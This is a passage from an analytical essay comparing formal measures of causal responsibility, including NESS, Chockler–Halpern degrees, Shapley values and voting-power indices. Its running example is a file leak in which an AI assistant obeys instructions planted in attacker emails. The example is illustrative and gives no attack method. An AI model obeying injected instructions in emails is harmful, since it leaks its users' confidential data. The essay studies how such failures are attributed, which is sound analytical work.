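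| Each planted email | 1 | 1/19 | 1 | 1/7 |

The two counts rank the link and the assistant in opposite orders, and the strong count gives the link no more than it gives a single email. Braham and van Hees reject the strong count because of a similar case. A five-member committee adopts a proposal if the first member votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote for it. The first member's vote is a minimal sufficient set by itself, while each of the other votes belongs to three minimal sufficient sets of three votes. The strong count gives the first member 1/13 and each of the others 3/13.

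They call this allocation questionable because the first member can do alone what the others can do only in groups of three. The weak count gives the first member 11/23 and each of the others 3/23. The link is in the same position as the first member. If the attackers had sent ten emails, the link's share under the strong count would have fallen to 1/21, although the link would still have been enough to leak the file without any of the emails. Under the weak count, its share would have been slightly less than 1/2.

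The usual argument for the strong version is that it leaves out irrelevant events such as the child's twigs. The weak count also gives these events no share. If we add the child to the list of events, every set in which a given walker is necessary comes in two forms, one with the child and one without. Every walker's count doubles, the child's count is zero, and the shares stay the same.

However, the weak count still depends on how the investigator lists the relevant conditions. If the report has a single variable for "a planted email is present", the counts are 3 for the link, 1 for the assistant's weakness and 1 for the email, giving shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Braham and van Hees find the same shares when one toxin is enough to kill a river's fish and two others kill them only in combination. Listing the three emails separately raises the assistant's share from 1/5 to 7/19. The weak count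 still puts the link ahead of the assistant, which seems reasonable, but it is hard to see why the exact shares should depend on whether the attackers sent one email or three.

### One party with several actions

Parties often contribute more than one condition. Suppose three firms each dump a different toxin into a river, and any one of the toxins would have killed the fish. Each firm has a share of 1/3. If the first firm then buys the third and keeps dumping both toxins, counting by firm gives each of the two remaining firms a share of 1/2, even though the river contains the same toxins as before. Braham and van Hees therefore calculate a share for each action first and then add up each party's shares, which gives the first firm 2/3 and the second 1/3. By this method, an attacker who sent all three emails would have a share of 3/19.

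They treat quantities the same way, dividing them into equal units and counting each unit as an action. In Halpern's pollution example, one company dumped 100 kilograms and the other dumped 60. Dividing these into 20-kilogram units gives the first company five units and the second three, and any four of the eight are enough to kill the fish. Each unit has a share of 1/8, so the companies have 5/8 and 3/8. The smaller polluter gets a share even though it could not have killed the fish alone or saved them by stopping.

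Braham and van Hees warn that none of these numbers is a degree of responsibility, which also depends on factors such as a person's authority and how voluntarily they acted.

### What does "sufficient" mean?

Halpern objects that the NESS test seems precise but leaves "sufficient" undefined. Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison can take effect. Claire's poisoning the tea and Pamela's drinking it seem to form a sufficient set for Pamela's death, and the set is not sufficient without the poisoning. The poisoning therefore seems to pass the test, even though David's shot killed her.

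Wright answers that the poison was a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect, so the set must also include that condition, which was false. Halpern agrees that this fact matters but doesn't see how it helps. The two original conditions guarantee that Pamela dies, because the poison kills her if she is alive when it takes effect, and otherwise she is already dead.

The set may also leave out conditions needed to guarantee Pamela's death. Some people might be immune to the poison, or somebody might have given her an antidote, so we would have to add "Pamela was not immune" and "nobody gave her an antidote" to the set. Halpern asks where these additions would stop.

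Wright later distinguished two kinds of sufficiency. A set is *lawfully* sufficient if the outcome follows from it by the laws of nature. It is *causally* sufficient only if it fulfills every condition of a causal law that leads to the outcome. Wright and Puppe apply this to a victim who drinks a lethal poison and is then beheaded before it works. All the conditions of the law of death by bleeding were met, but not all those of the law of death by poisoning, so only the beheading was a cause.

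This gives the right verdict, but it requires us to know which steps each causal law contains. Halpern complains that Wright leaves "causal law" undefined, and recommends structural equations because they make the laws explicit.

Braham and van Hees's shares have the same problem with preemption. If outsiders had already downloaded the file through the link, the assistant's weakness would still have a share of 7/19. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, traces this to the game theory behind the shares, which connects people's actions directly to the outcome without representing the steps in between.

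### Beckers's three definitions

The philosopher Sander Beckers proposed a way to combine the two approaches in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020). Wright opposed using structural equations, but Beckers observes that Wright's description of a causal law closely resembles Judea Pearl's description of a structural equation. Both specify what will follow from certain conditions, and both work in only one direction. Beckers therefore uses the equations as the causal laws.

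Halpern had already sketched something similar in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008). Beckers found that the sketch misses some but-for causes. For example, if a supervisor shoots someone because a trainee assassin failed to, the sketch does not count the supervisor's shot as a cause of the death.

In Beckers's version, a set of conditions is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome occurs whatever values all the other variables in the model take, including those for intermediate steps. There are then three definitions of a cause:

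- **Direct NESS.** The cause and the outcome both happened, and some set of actual conditions is sufficient for the outcome with the cause but not without it.
- **NESS along a path.** A chain of direct NESS causes leads from the cause to the outcome.
- **Counterfactual NESS (CNESS).** The cause is a NESS cause along some path, and there is an alternative to it that would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome along that path or any part of it.

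Beckers separates the three with a story about two assassins. Both shoot at a victim, but the first assassin's bullet arrives first, and the victim collapses out of the way of the second. The equations have the same form as those for the two rocks and the bottle:

- First bullet hits = First assassin shoots
- Second bullet hits = Second assassin shoots and not (First bullet hits)
- Victim dies = First bullet hits or Second bullet hits

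The first assassin's shot is a NESS cause of the death, but not a direct one. It is a direct NESS cause of the bullet's hitting, which is a direct NESS cause of the death. The shot is not a direct cause of the death because it doesn't guarantee the death on its own if we can set both "hits" variables to 0, and once we include "First bullet hits", we no longer need the shot. The second assassin's shot is not a NESS cause, because that bullet never hit.

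Now suppose the first assassin doesn't shoot, and the second assassin's bullet kills the victim. The first bullet doesn't hit because the first assassin holds fire, the second bullet hits because the first doesn't, and the victim dies. Each step is a direct NESS cause of the next, so holding fire is a NESS cause of the death, a result Beckers calls absurd.

CNESS avoids it by comparing the paths. The path from holding fire to the death runs through both "hits" variables. If the first assassin had shot instead, the death would have come about through "First bullet hits" alone, which is on the same path, so holding fire is not a CNESS cause. In the original story, the first assassin's shot led to the death through "First bullet hits". Holding fire would have led to it only through "Second bullet hits", which is not on that path, so the shot is a CNESS cause.

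| What happened | Action | Direct NESS | NESS | CNESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assassins shoot; the first bullet kills | First assassin shoots | No | Yes | Yes |
| | Second assassin shoots | No | No | No |
| Only the second assassin shoots | First assassin holds fire | No | Yes | No |
| | Second assassin shoots | No | Yes | Yes |

The same structure can arise with software. Suppose the agent in the earlier server example had behaved well and left the server alone, and the faulty script had then wiped it. Under the ordinary NESS definition, the agent's good behaviour would be a cause of the loss. An investigator applying the NESS test to a chain of events therefore needs CNESS or something like it.

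The definition of sufficiency is still open to dispute. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) combines six definitions of sufficiency with two of necessity to give twelve definitions of a cause. Beckers argues that one of the twelve is better than the rest, but with so many candidates, Halpern seems to have been right to ask what sufficiency means.

### Why the NESS causes are the members of the repair sets

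The NESS test starts from sets of conditions that were enough for the failure, while the modified Halpern–Pearl definition starts from changes that would have prevented it. In the leaked-file example, both pick out the same five conditions. Du and Chen (2026) prove in the supplement to *Audita* that the two agree for a large class of failures. Audita is a system for auditing failures in groups of AI agents and robots.

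The proof applies to monotone models, in which adding a fault never prevents the failure. The first step is to show that holding other variables at their actual values, as the modified definition allows, never helps prevent the failure. Removing faults can only remove other faults downstream, and holding any of those downstream faults in place can only make the failure more likely to persist. The causes under the modified definition are therefore exactly the minimal repair sets, even if the model includes intermediate steps.

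The second step is to prove that a condition belongs to some minimal repair set exactly when it belongs to some minimal sufficient set. The same result holds for explanations of machine-learning predictions. Suppose first that a condition belongs to a minimal repair set. The repair would fail without it, so the rest of the repair leaves some minimal sufficient set untouched. That set must contain the condition, which therefore passes the NESS test.

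To show the other direction, we can start with E1, which belongs to the minimal sufficient set {A, E1}. Each of the other minimal sufficient sets has at least one member outside {A, E1}, because otherwise it would lie inside that set, which would then not be minimal. We can choose one of these outside members from each: L from {L}, E2 from {A, E2} and E3 from {A, E3}. Adding E1 gives {L, E1, E2, E3}, which includes at least one member of every sufficient set. E1 is its only member from {A, E1}, so E1 must stay when we discard unnecessary members, and it therefore belongs to a minimal repair set. The same argument works for any other condition that passes the test. Starting from A gives {L, A, E2, E3}, which reduces to {L, A} once we discard the unnecessary emails, E2 and E3.

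In models that are not monotone, the two approaches can disagree. Beckers gives a variant of the story about the unfired gun. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot. C, who fires only if B does not, then shoots the prisoner dead. If A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, C would have held fire and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved the prisoner, so under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, A's loading the gun is part of a cause of the death. It isn't a NESS cause, because a loaded gun helps to kill someone only if somebody fires it, and nobody fired B's. Most people would agree with the NESS test's result here.

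### The same causes with different degrees

Du and Chen state their result only for what counts as a cause. To be a cause, a condition needs to belong to at least one minimal sufficient set, or equivalently to at least one minimal repair set. A degree of responsibility depends on further facts about those sets, and the theorem allows different measures to use different facts. In monotone models like the leaked-file example, the Chockler–Halpern degree depends on the size of the smallest repair set that contains the condition. Braham and van Hees's share depends on how many sufficient sets would not be sufficient without the condition, compared with the numbers for the other conditions.

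| Condition | Chockler–Halpern degree | Share, weak count | Share, strong count |
|---|---|---|---|
| L: the link is public | 1/2 | 9/19 | 1/7 |
| A: the assistant obeys emails | 1/2 | 7/19 | 3/7 |
| Each planted email | 1/4 | 1/19 | 1/7 |

All three measures give a positive number to the same five conditions, but they differ on whether the administrator's link mattered more than, less than, or as much as the assistant's weakness.

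A cause's degree and its share can differ even when every cause has the same standing. In the 11–0 election, each voter has a degree of 1/6 but a share of 1/11. In the 6–5 election, each winning voter has a degree of 1 but a share of only 1/6, because the shares must add up to 1.

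## Why do the measures rank the same causes differently?

The measures rank the same causes differently because each counts something different about the same list of minimal sufficient sets. In the leaked-file example, the public link counts for more than the assistant's weakness, for less, or for exactly as much, depending on the measure. *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* proves that, for database answers, this list alone determines which facts are causes, what degree of responsibility each one has, and the smallest number of deletions that would remove the answer. The shares based on sufficient sets also follow from the list.

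For example, the Shapley value, the best-known way to divide a total among contributors, can rank either the link or the assistant first, depending on how someone turns the failure into numbers.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 as a way of dividing what a group of players earns by cooperating. A game in this sense is a list of players and a function v that gives the amount each subset of them could earn, with nothing for the empty set. Suppose the players join one at a time in a random order, and each receives the amount by which the group's earnings rise on that player's arrival. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders:

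Shapley(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of players, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out player i. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Shapley proved that no other division meets certain conditions, which modern authors usually state as four axioms:

- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every group of the others get the same value.
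- **Null player.** A player who never adds anything gets 0.
- **Linearity.** If we add two games together, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in the two games.
- **Efficiency.** The values add up to what the whole group earns.

These axioms allow only one answer. In a game where a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of a particular group M and 0 otherwise, players outside M get 0 by the null-player axiom. The members of M get equal values by symmetry, and these add up to 1 by efficiency, so each member gets 1/|M|. We can build every other game by adding and subtracting multiples of such games, so linearity determines the values in those games too.

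### The leaked file as a game

A leak has no earnings to divide, so someone has to assign them. Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues did this for databases in *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019), where the players are stored facts and the aim is to measure how much each fact contributed to an answer. If the answer is simply yes, a set of facts earns 1 when it is enough to produce that answer and 0 otherwise.

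For the leak, the players are the five conditions, and a set of conditions has value 1 if it is sufficient for the leak and 0 otherwise. If the conditions are added one at a time in a random order, one of them makes the set sufficient and gets the full value of 1. A condition's Shapley value is the proportion of the 120 possible orders in which it makes the set sufficient.

A planted email such as E1 does this only if the assistant's weakness (A) comes first and the email second. The other three conditions can follow in any order, so this happens in 6 of the 120 possible orders, which gives a value of 0.05.

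The weakness is decisive if it arrives after at least one email but before the link (L). It arrives before the link in 60 of the 120 orders, but in 24 of those it comes first, before any email. That leaves 36 orders, so its value is 36/120, or 0.30.

The link completes the leak in the remaining 66 orders, so its value is 0.55. The five values add up to 1, as efficiency requires.

Braham and van Hees's weak count uses the same cases, those in which adding a condition makes a set sufficient, but counts each set once instead of weighting it by the number of orders. Livshits and colleagues prove that this count also underlies a database measure called the causal effect. To calculate the link's causal effect, suppose we toss a coin to decide whether to keep each of the other four conditions. The leak is certain if the link is present and has probability 7/16 if it is absent, so the link's causal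 effect is the difference, 9/16. The same calculation gives 7/16 for the weakness and 1/16 for each email. These effects are in the same proportions as the weak count's shares of 9/19, 7/19 and 1/19.

### Do the axioms settle the matter?

*Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) argues that the Shapley value is not the only reasonable measure of a condition's contribution. Shapley's axioms allow only one division of a given game, but they don't determine which game represents a failure. *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2025), by the same authors, adds that nobody has justified the choice of a yes-or-no game.

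They examine what each axiom means when the game is about a yes-or-no answer. They consider symmetry and the null-player axiom still sensible, and would strengthen the null-player axiom so that a condition scores 0 if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set and more than 0 otherwise.

Linearity makes no sense for yes-or-no games, because their values can only be 0 or 1, and adding two games that both have the value 1 gives 2.

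Efficiency makes sense, but they question why the total should be 1 for every failure. With a fixed total, any new contributor changes every other contributor's score. If the attackers had sent ten emails instead of three, the link's value would have fallen from 0.55 to about 0.51 and the weakness's value would have risen from 0.30 to about 0.42, although the link and the weakness themselves would have been the same.

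The total to be divided depends on the game. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two autonomous vehicles that approach a junction in snow. Neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so there would still have been a 0.12 chance that both would have failed to stop and crashed. Mu and Najib therefore divide only the 0.88 that braking could have avoided. The first vehicle gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first was more likely to stop if it braked.

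The choice of game also matters for SHAP, a popular Shapley-based score for explaining machine-learning classifiers' predictions. SHAP values a set of input features by averaging the classifier's output over every way of filling in the other features. Bienvenu and colleagues cite work showing that SHAP scores do not reliably separate relevant features from irrelevant ones.

### Weighted sums of minimal supports

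Bienvenu and colleagues propose two further properties that a good measure should have. They state them in terms of "minimal supports", the database name for minimal sufficient sets. All other things being equal:

- a fact that appears in smaller minimal supports should have a higher score;
- a fact that appears in more minimal supports should have a higher score.

"All other things being equal" is hard to define exactly because minimal supports can overlap. In one of their examples, one fact belongs to two supports of size three, while another belongs to one of size three and one of size four. The first fact has the lower yes-or-no Shapley value despite its apparent advantage, because its supports overlap with further supports that contain neither fact. Their formal definition therefore pairs up the supports of the two facts and requires the overlaps to match as well.

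In the leaked-file example, the first property ranks the link above each email, because the link is sufficient alone and an email also needs the assistant's weakness. The second ranks the weakness above each email, because the weakness belongs to three minimal sufficient sets and each email belongs to one. Neither property ranks the link against the weakness, because both apply only when other things are equal, and here the link belongs to a smaller set while the weakness belongs to more sets.

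Bienvenu and colleagues then define a family of measures that have both properties, the weighted sums of minimal supports. A condition's score is

score(c) = Σ w(|M|), summed over every minimal sufficient set M that contains c.

The weight w can be any positive number that gets smaller as the set gets larger. The simplest choice is 1/|M|, which gives each minimal sufficient set one unit and splits it equally among the members. The link is the only member of its set, so it scores 1. The weakness gets half a unit from each of its three sets and scores 1.5. Each email gets half a unit from its only set and scores 0.5. The scores add up to 4, the number of minimal sufficient sets.

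Dividing these scores by 4 gives the Deegan–Packel index, a measure of voting power that *The inverse problem for power distributions in committees* (2014) defines for minimal winning coalitions. *Lexicographic Ranking based on Minimal Winning Coalitions* (2022) also describes the Public Good index, which counts memberships regardless of coalition size and is the same measure as Braham and van Hees's strong count.

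The assistant's weakness ranks first with the weight 1/|M|, but not with every weight. With 1/|M|², the link still scores 1 but the weakness scores only 3/4. Bienvenu and colleagues give two extreme weights. One always favours the condition with the smallest minimal support, which puts the link ahead, and the other always favours the condition with the most minimal supports, which puts the weakness ahead.

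Every measure in this family is also provably the Shapley value of some game. For the weight 1/|M|, each set of conditions in the game has a value equal to the number of minimal sufficient sets it contains. If the conditions are added in a random order, the first email to join the weakness earns one unit of credit, and so do the second and third. In the yes-or-no game, the second and third emails earn nothing because the leak has already happened. Readers of a report that mentions only "the Shapley value" therefore can't tell whether the administrator or the developer ranks first.

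### The measures side by side

| Measure | Link (L) | Weakness (A) | Each email | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler–Halpern degree | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Other changes needed before the leak depends on the condition |
| Shapley value, yes-or-no game | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | Orders of arrival in which the condition completes the leak |
| Braham–van Hees share, weak count | 9/19 (0.47) | 7/19 (0.37) | 1/19 (0.05) | Sufficient sets that need the condition |
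| Braham–van Hees share, strong count | 1/7 (0.14) | 3/7 (0.43) | 1/7 (0.14) | Minimal sufficient sets that contain the condition |
| Weighted sum with weight 1/\|M\| | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | The condition's equal portion of each minimal sufficient set |

The numbers in different rows are on different scales, so only the order within a row is comparable.

The Chockler–Halpern degree gives the link and the weakness the same score because the smallest repair that includes either one is the same pair, {L, A}. The score for a cause is based on the size of the smallest set of fixes that would prevent the leak and in which fixing that cause is necessary. The number of routes that ran through the assistant doesn't affect it.

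The yes-or-no Shapley value and the weak count rank the link first because it could cause a leak without any other condition. Both measure how often adding a condition would have caused a leak if only some of the others had been in place. Adding the link would have caused one whenever the assistant's route was still blocked, while adding the weakness would have caused one only if there was also an email.

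The weighted sum and the strong count rank the weakness first because three of the four minimal sufficient sets include it. Both measure how much of the full list of routes involves a condition. But the strong count ranks the link equal to a single email, so it lacks the first of the two properties above.

Ranking the weakness above the link is harder to defend than ranking the link above the weakness. Whenever adding the weakness to some of the other conditions would complete a leak, adding the link instead would complete it too. It seems odd for the link to score lower when it can do everything the weakness can. Voting theorists have a similar requirement, called monotonicity, and *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (2008) notes that the Deegan–Packel and Public Good indices do not always satisfy it.

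The weighted sum also depends on how the investigator lists the emails. If one variable covers all of them, the link scores 1 and the weakness scores 0.5. If two emails are listed separately, the link and the weakness both score 1, and with ten the weakness scores 5. The yes-or-no Shapley value and the weak count rank the link above the weakness for any number of emails.

The weighted sum can be easier to compute. Livshits and colleagues prove that exact yes-or-no Shapley values are intractable even for some simple database queries, though sampling random orders gives good approximations. Bienvenu and colleagues show that weighted sums are fast to compute for a broad class that includes those queries, because this only requires counting the minimal supports of each size. The advantage disappears for many questions about paths through a network, where even that counting is intractable.

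### One condition against a pair

A smaller case isolates the disagreement about conditions that are sufficient on their own. Suppose a failure happens if either condition a holds or conditions b and c both hold, and suppose all three hold. The leak has this form if we treat the emails as one condition.

The minimal repair sets are {a, b} and {a, c}, so all three conditions have a Chockler–Halpern degree of 1/2. The other measures, apart from the strong count, put a first:

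| Measure | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler–Halpern degree | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value, yes-or-no game | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Braham–van Hees share, weak count | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Braham–van Hees share, strong count | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weighted sum with weight 1/\|M\| | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Several database researchers count the tie against the Chockler–Halpern degree. Livshits and colleagues discuss a network in which two points are connected by a direct link, a route of two links and a route of three. All six links have degree 1/3, but their Shapley values are 35/60 for the direct link, 8/60 for each link in the two-link route and 3/60 for each link in the three-link route. *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2020) also says that equal degrees may be counterintuitive when one link connects the points directly. The tie between a, b and c also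 violates Bienvenu and colleagues' first property, because a belongs to a smaller minimal support than b or c.

For someone planning repairs, however, the tie is correct. Fixing only a leaves b and c in place, and fixing only b leaves a in place. Whichever of the three they fix first, one more repair is enough. The fact that a could have caused the failure by itself matters for a different question.

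The three-condition case also shows where the Shapley value and the weighted sum differ. Giving each minimal sufficient set one unit yields 1 for a and 1/2 each for b and c. When all three conditions hold, this counts two units although there was only one failure. Subtracting the extra unit, one third from each condition, gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which are the yes-or-no Shapley values. The same kind of correction in the leaked-file example lowers the weakness from 1.5 to 0.30 but the link only from 1 to 0.55, because the weakness's three sets overlap so much.

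Game theorists can replace linearity with an axiom called transfer, which makes sense for yes-or-no games. It requires that a player's value for "either outcome happens" plus the player's value for "both happen" equal the sum of the player's values for the two outcomes separately. Together with the other three axioms, transfer again singles out the Shapley value. Bienvenu and colleagues doubt that transfer is obviously desirable, but note that their weighted sums satisfy it.

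That remark is mistaken. Suppose the first outcome is "a holds" and the second is "b and c hold". Under the weighted sum, a scores 1 for "either" and 1/3 for "both", a total of 4/3. But a scores 1 for the first outcome alone and 0 for the second, a total of 1, so the weighted sum violates transfer. The Shapley value satisfies it, since a scores 2/3 for "either" and 1/3 for "both", which also total 1. Someone who accepts transfer and wants the scores to add up to 1 therefore has a reason to choose the yes-or-no Shapley value over the weighted sum. The argument against uniqueness still holds, but it depends on rejecting transfer or the fixed total.

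### When a condition can also prevent the failure

Some conditions, such as a working spam filter, can prevent a failure. *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2026) extends both the yes-or-no Shapley value and the weighted sums to cases that include such conditions.

Their example is a database of recipes and the question of whether any dish contains fish but not meat. Matelote meunière does, so the answer is yes, while matelote pochouse contains both. If we look for minimal sets of stored facts as before, "the pochouse contains fish" seems sufficient, because on its own it describes a fish dish with no meat. But the pochouse also contains meat, so it isn't why the answer is yes.

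Bienvenu and colleagues offer two solutions, both of which exclude the pochouse. The first treats absences as facts, so the explanation becomes "the meunière contains fish, and it does not contain meat". They call this set a signed support. The second lists only facts that are present, but checks every required absence against the whole database. The explanation is then just "the meunière contains fish", which they call a positive support. Under either solution, the simplest weighted sum still gives each minimal support one unit and splits it equally among the support's members.

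The choice between signed and positive supports decides whether a missing safeguard gets a score. Suppose a file leaks because an assistant obeys emails, one planted email arrives and nobody has turned on a filter that would have blocked it. With signed supports, the assistant's weakness, the email and the missing filter each score 1/3. With positive supports, the weakness and the email each score 1/2 and the missing filter gets no score. Signed supports seem better suited to investigating whether someone should have installed the filter. However, the number of absent things can be enormous, and Bienvenu and colleagues warn that including them can lower the scores of the facts that are present.

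An earlier approach kept the yes-or-no Shapley value and let it go negative. A fact's score rises when adding the fact changes the answer from no to yes, and falls when adding it changes the answer from yes to no. These effects can cancel. Suppose the question is whether any dish has either meat and wine, or fish and no wine. The pochouse has meat, fish and wine. Its wine lets it qualify as a dish with meat and wine, but stops it from qualifying as a fish dish without wine. The two effects are equal, so the wine scores 0, even though the pochouse qualifies only through its meat and wine.

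## Does an additional cause make the others less responsible?

Suppose a contractor had also posted the confidential file on a public website at the same moment it leaked through the link and the assistant. The link's Chockler–Halpern degree would then fall from 1/2 to 1/3, because one more thing would have to change before the leak depended on the link. That makes sense if the number is for planning repairs. But if it is meant to show how accountable the administrator should be for the leak, it seems odd that someone else's carelessness would lower it.

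Philosophers disagree about whether causation comes in degrees and, if it does, whether a person's responsibility should follow those degrees. *Graded causation and moral responsibility* (Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs, 2024) defends a principle that Sara Bernstein named Proportionality. It holds that, other things being equal, a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to the degree to which their actions or omissions caused it. "Other things being equal" here means that people don't differ in what they knew or in whether they had a reasonable alternative.

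### Closeness to necessity and closeness to sufficiency

The philosopher Carolina Sartorio came to the question from the ethics of war. Some theorists argue that civilians are not legitimate targets because they contribute so little to an unjust war, which assumes that causal contributions have sizes. Sartorio (2020), in *More of a Cause?*, argues that this is an illusion. Her argument uses two criteria for how much a cause contributes to an effect:

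- **Necessity criterion.** A cause contributes more the closer it comes to being necessary for the effect.
- **Sufficiency criterion.** A cause contributes more the closer it comes to being sufficient for the effect.

Each criterion seems right for some cases. *Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas, 2022) describes the shootings that Sartorio uses to show this. If a lone gunman kills a victim, the death depends entirely on that gunman. If many gunmen hit the victim at the same instant and any one bullet would have been enough, the victim would still have died had any one of them not fired. Each gunman in the group seems to contribute less than the lone gunman, as the necessity criterion implies.

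Now suppose the lone gunman's bullet hits a bird and slows down too much to kill anyone by itself. The bird dislodges a boulder, which is too small to kill the victim by itself, but the bullet and the boulder together are enough. The sufficiency criterion implies that the gunman contributes less than if the bullet had killed the victim unaided, and this seems right.

It is harder to compare the gunman in the crowd with the gunman whose bullet hit the bird, because the first bullet was sufficient but not necessary and the second was necessary but not sufficient. Sartorio writes that she is "at a loss about what to say" on which gunman contributed more.

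Sartorio's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* describes a cook who makes a bean dish with black beans, though any beans would have done, and with cilantro, which no other herb could replace. The beans contribute more by the sufficiency criterion, and the cilantro contributes more by the necessity criterion. Sartorio argues that if contributions had sizes, several equally plausible criteria would measure them, and we would have no principled way to choose among the criteria when they conflicted. She concludes that every cause contributes, but that it makes no sense to ask which contributes more.

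The leaked file creates the same conflict. The Chockler–Halpern degree measures how close a condition is to being necessary, and here it depends on the smallest minimal repair set containing that condition. Using the smallest minimal sufficient set instead gives a matching measure of how close the condition is to being sufficient.

| Condition | Closeness to necessity (Chockler–Halpern degree) | Closeness to sufficiency (1 / size of smallest sufficient set) |
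|---|---|---|
| L: the link is public | 1/2 | 1 |
| A: the assistant obeys emails | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each planted email | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The assistant's weakness ties with the link by closeness to necessity, but with the emails by closeness to sufficiency.

### Five polluted rivers

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs think we can choose between the criteria once we know what the measure is for. They want a concept of causal contribution that works with Proportionality, whether or not it matches the way people talk. They test the criteria on five cases in which companies dump chemicals into a river and a species of fish dies out. It takes ten units to kill the fish.

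In the first case, company A dumps nine units and company B dumps one. The fish would have survived if either company had held back, but A still seems more responsible than B. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs say this is because A contributed more.

In the second case, A alone dumps all ten units. In the third, A and B dump five units each. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs judge A less responsible in the third case than in the second, because A's five units would not have killed the fish on their own.

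The Chockler–Halpern degree does not reflect either difference. In all three cases, each company could have saved the fish by not dumping, so each has a degree of 1, whether it dumped one unit or ten. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs therefore require that a measure not automatically give the same value to every necessary cause.

In the fourth case, A and B each dump ten units, so either alone would have killed the fish. The fifth case adds a third company, C, which also dumps ten. A does the same thing in both cases, and Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs hold that it is equally responsible in both. But A's Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when C is added. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs therefore also require that a cause's contribution not shrink merely because there are more independent causes.

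| Case | Units dumped | Chockler–Halpern degree | Fraction of a lethal dose supplied (at most 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 9, B: 1 | 1 each | A: 9/10, B: 1/10 |
| 2 | A: 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A: 5, B: 5 | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| 4 | A: 10, B: 10 | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| 5 | A: 10, B: 10, C: 10 | 1/3 each | 1 each |

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs don't propose a formula, but the last column shows one simple way to measure closeness to sufficiency in these cases. This measure meets both requirements, while Braham and van Hees's shares meet only the first. If each unit counts as a separate action, the companies in the first case have shares of 9/10 and 1/10, but A's share still falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when C joins.

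The word "independent" matters in the second requirement. Suppose A dumps ten units of a chemical, and B adds five units of another that also poisons the fish but halves the effect of A's. A's chemical is no longer enough on its own, so A's contribution is smaller. By Proportionality, A is less responsible, although A had no control over what B did. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs accept that luck can affect responsibility in this way.

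### The pie fallacy

The philosopher Alex Kaiserman uses the name "pie fallacy" for the idea that every outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to divide among the people responsible for it. If this idea were right, A's share would have to shrink when C joined in. Kaiserman thinks that A's responsibility depends on A, the outcome and the relationship between them, and not on how responsible anyone else is. As Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs note, Michael Zimmerman pointed out in 1985 that wrongdoers could otherwise reduce their responsibility just by inviting a few more friends to participate.

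This is a serious objection to using the yes-or-no Shapley value or Braham and van Hees's shares as degrees of moral responsibility, because both divide a fixed total. It is weaker against the Chockler–Halpern degree, which doesn't divide anything. A's degree falls when C joins in because one more company would have to hold back before A's choice made a difference. To reject the Chockler–Halpern degree, we also have to believe that the need for another company to hold back has no bearing on A's responsibility.

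Chockler and Halpern believe that additional causes make the others less responsible, because a voter in an 11–0 election seems less responsible for the result than a winning voter in a 6–5 election. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs explain this intuition differently. When many people do the same thing, it comes to seem normal, and doing the right thing is harder when nobody else does it. If a thousand companies all dumped chemicals, we might partly excuse each of them because it followed an established norm, not because the fish would have died anyway.

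This explanation works better for pollution than for voting. A vote for the winning candidate usually needs no excuse, yet many people still feel that a voter in the 11–0 win mattered less.

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs also argue from the purpose of causal claims. If we know that A dumped ten units, we can predict that the fish will die and explain their deaths. C's chemicals don't make that knowledge less useful for either purpose, so A's contribution should stay the same. This is true of prediction and explanation, but someone who wants to prevent the next disaster needs to know about C.

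Under the sufficiency criterion, killers can no longer reduce their responsibility by inviting friends who duplicate the work, but they can still reduce it by inviting friends who share the work. Suppose it takes ten bullets to kill a victim, and ten assassins agree to fire one each. Each assassin is further from being sufficient for the death than a lone killer who fires all ten, so each is less responsible by Proportionality, even though any one of them could have saved the victim by refusing.

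The measure of how close a cause comes to being sufficient for the leak behaves the same way. The contractor's post wouldn't change any score in that measure's column. But if an investigator replaced the assistant's weakness with two conditions that were both needed, such as poor training and a missing filter, the score for each attacker's email would drop from 1/2 to 1/3.

### Being able to prevent the outcome

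Bernstein describes a pair of cases in which the two criteria conflict. In one, two assassins who don't know about each other shoot a victim at the same time, and either bullet would have been enough to kill. In the other, the victim is hardier and dies only because both bullets hit. Bernstein finds it unclear in which case each assassin is more responsible for the death.

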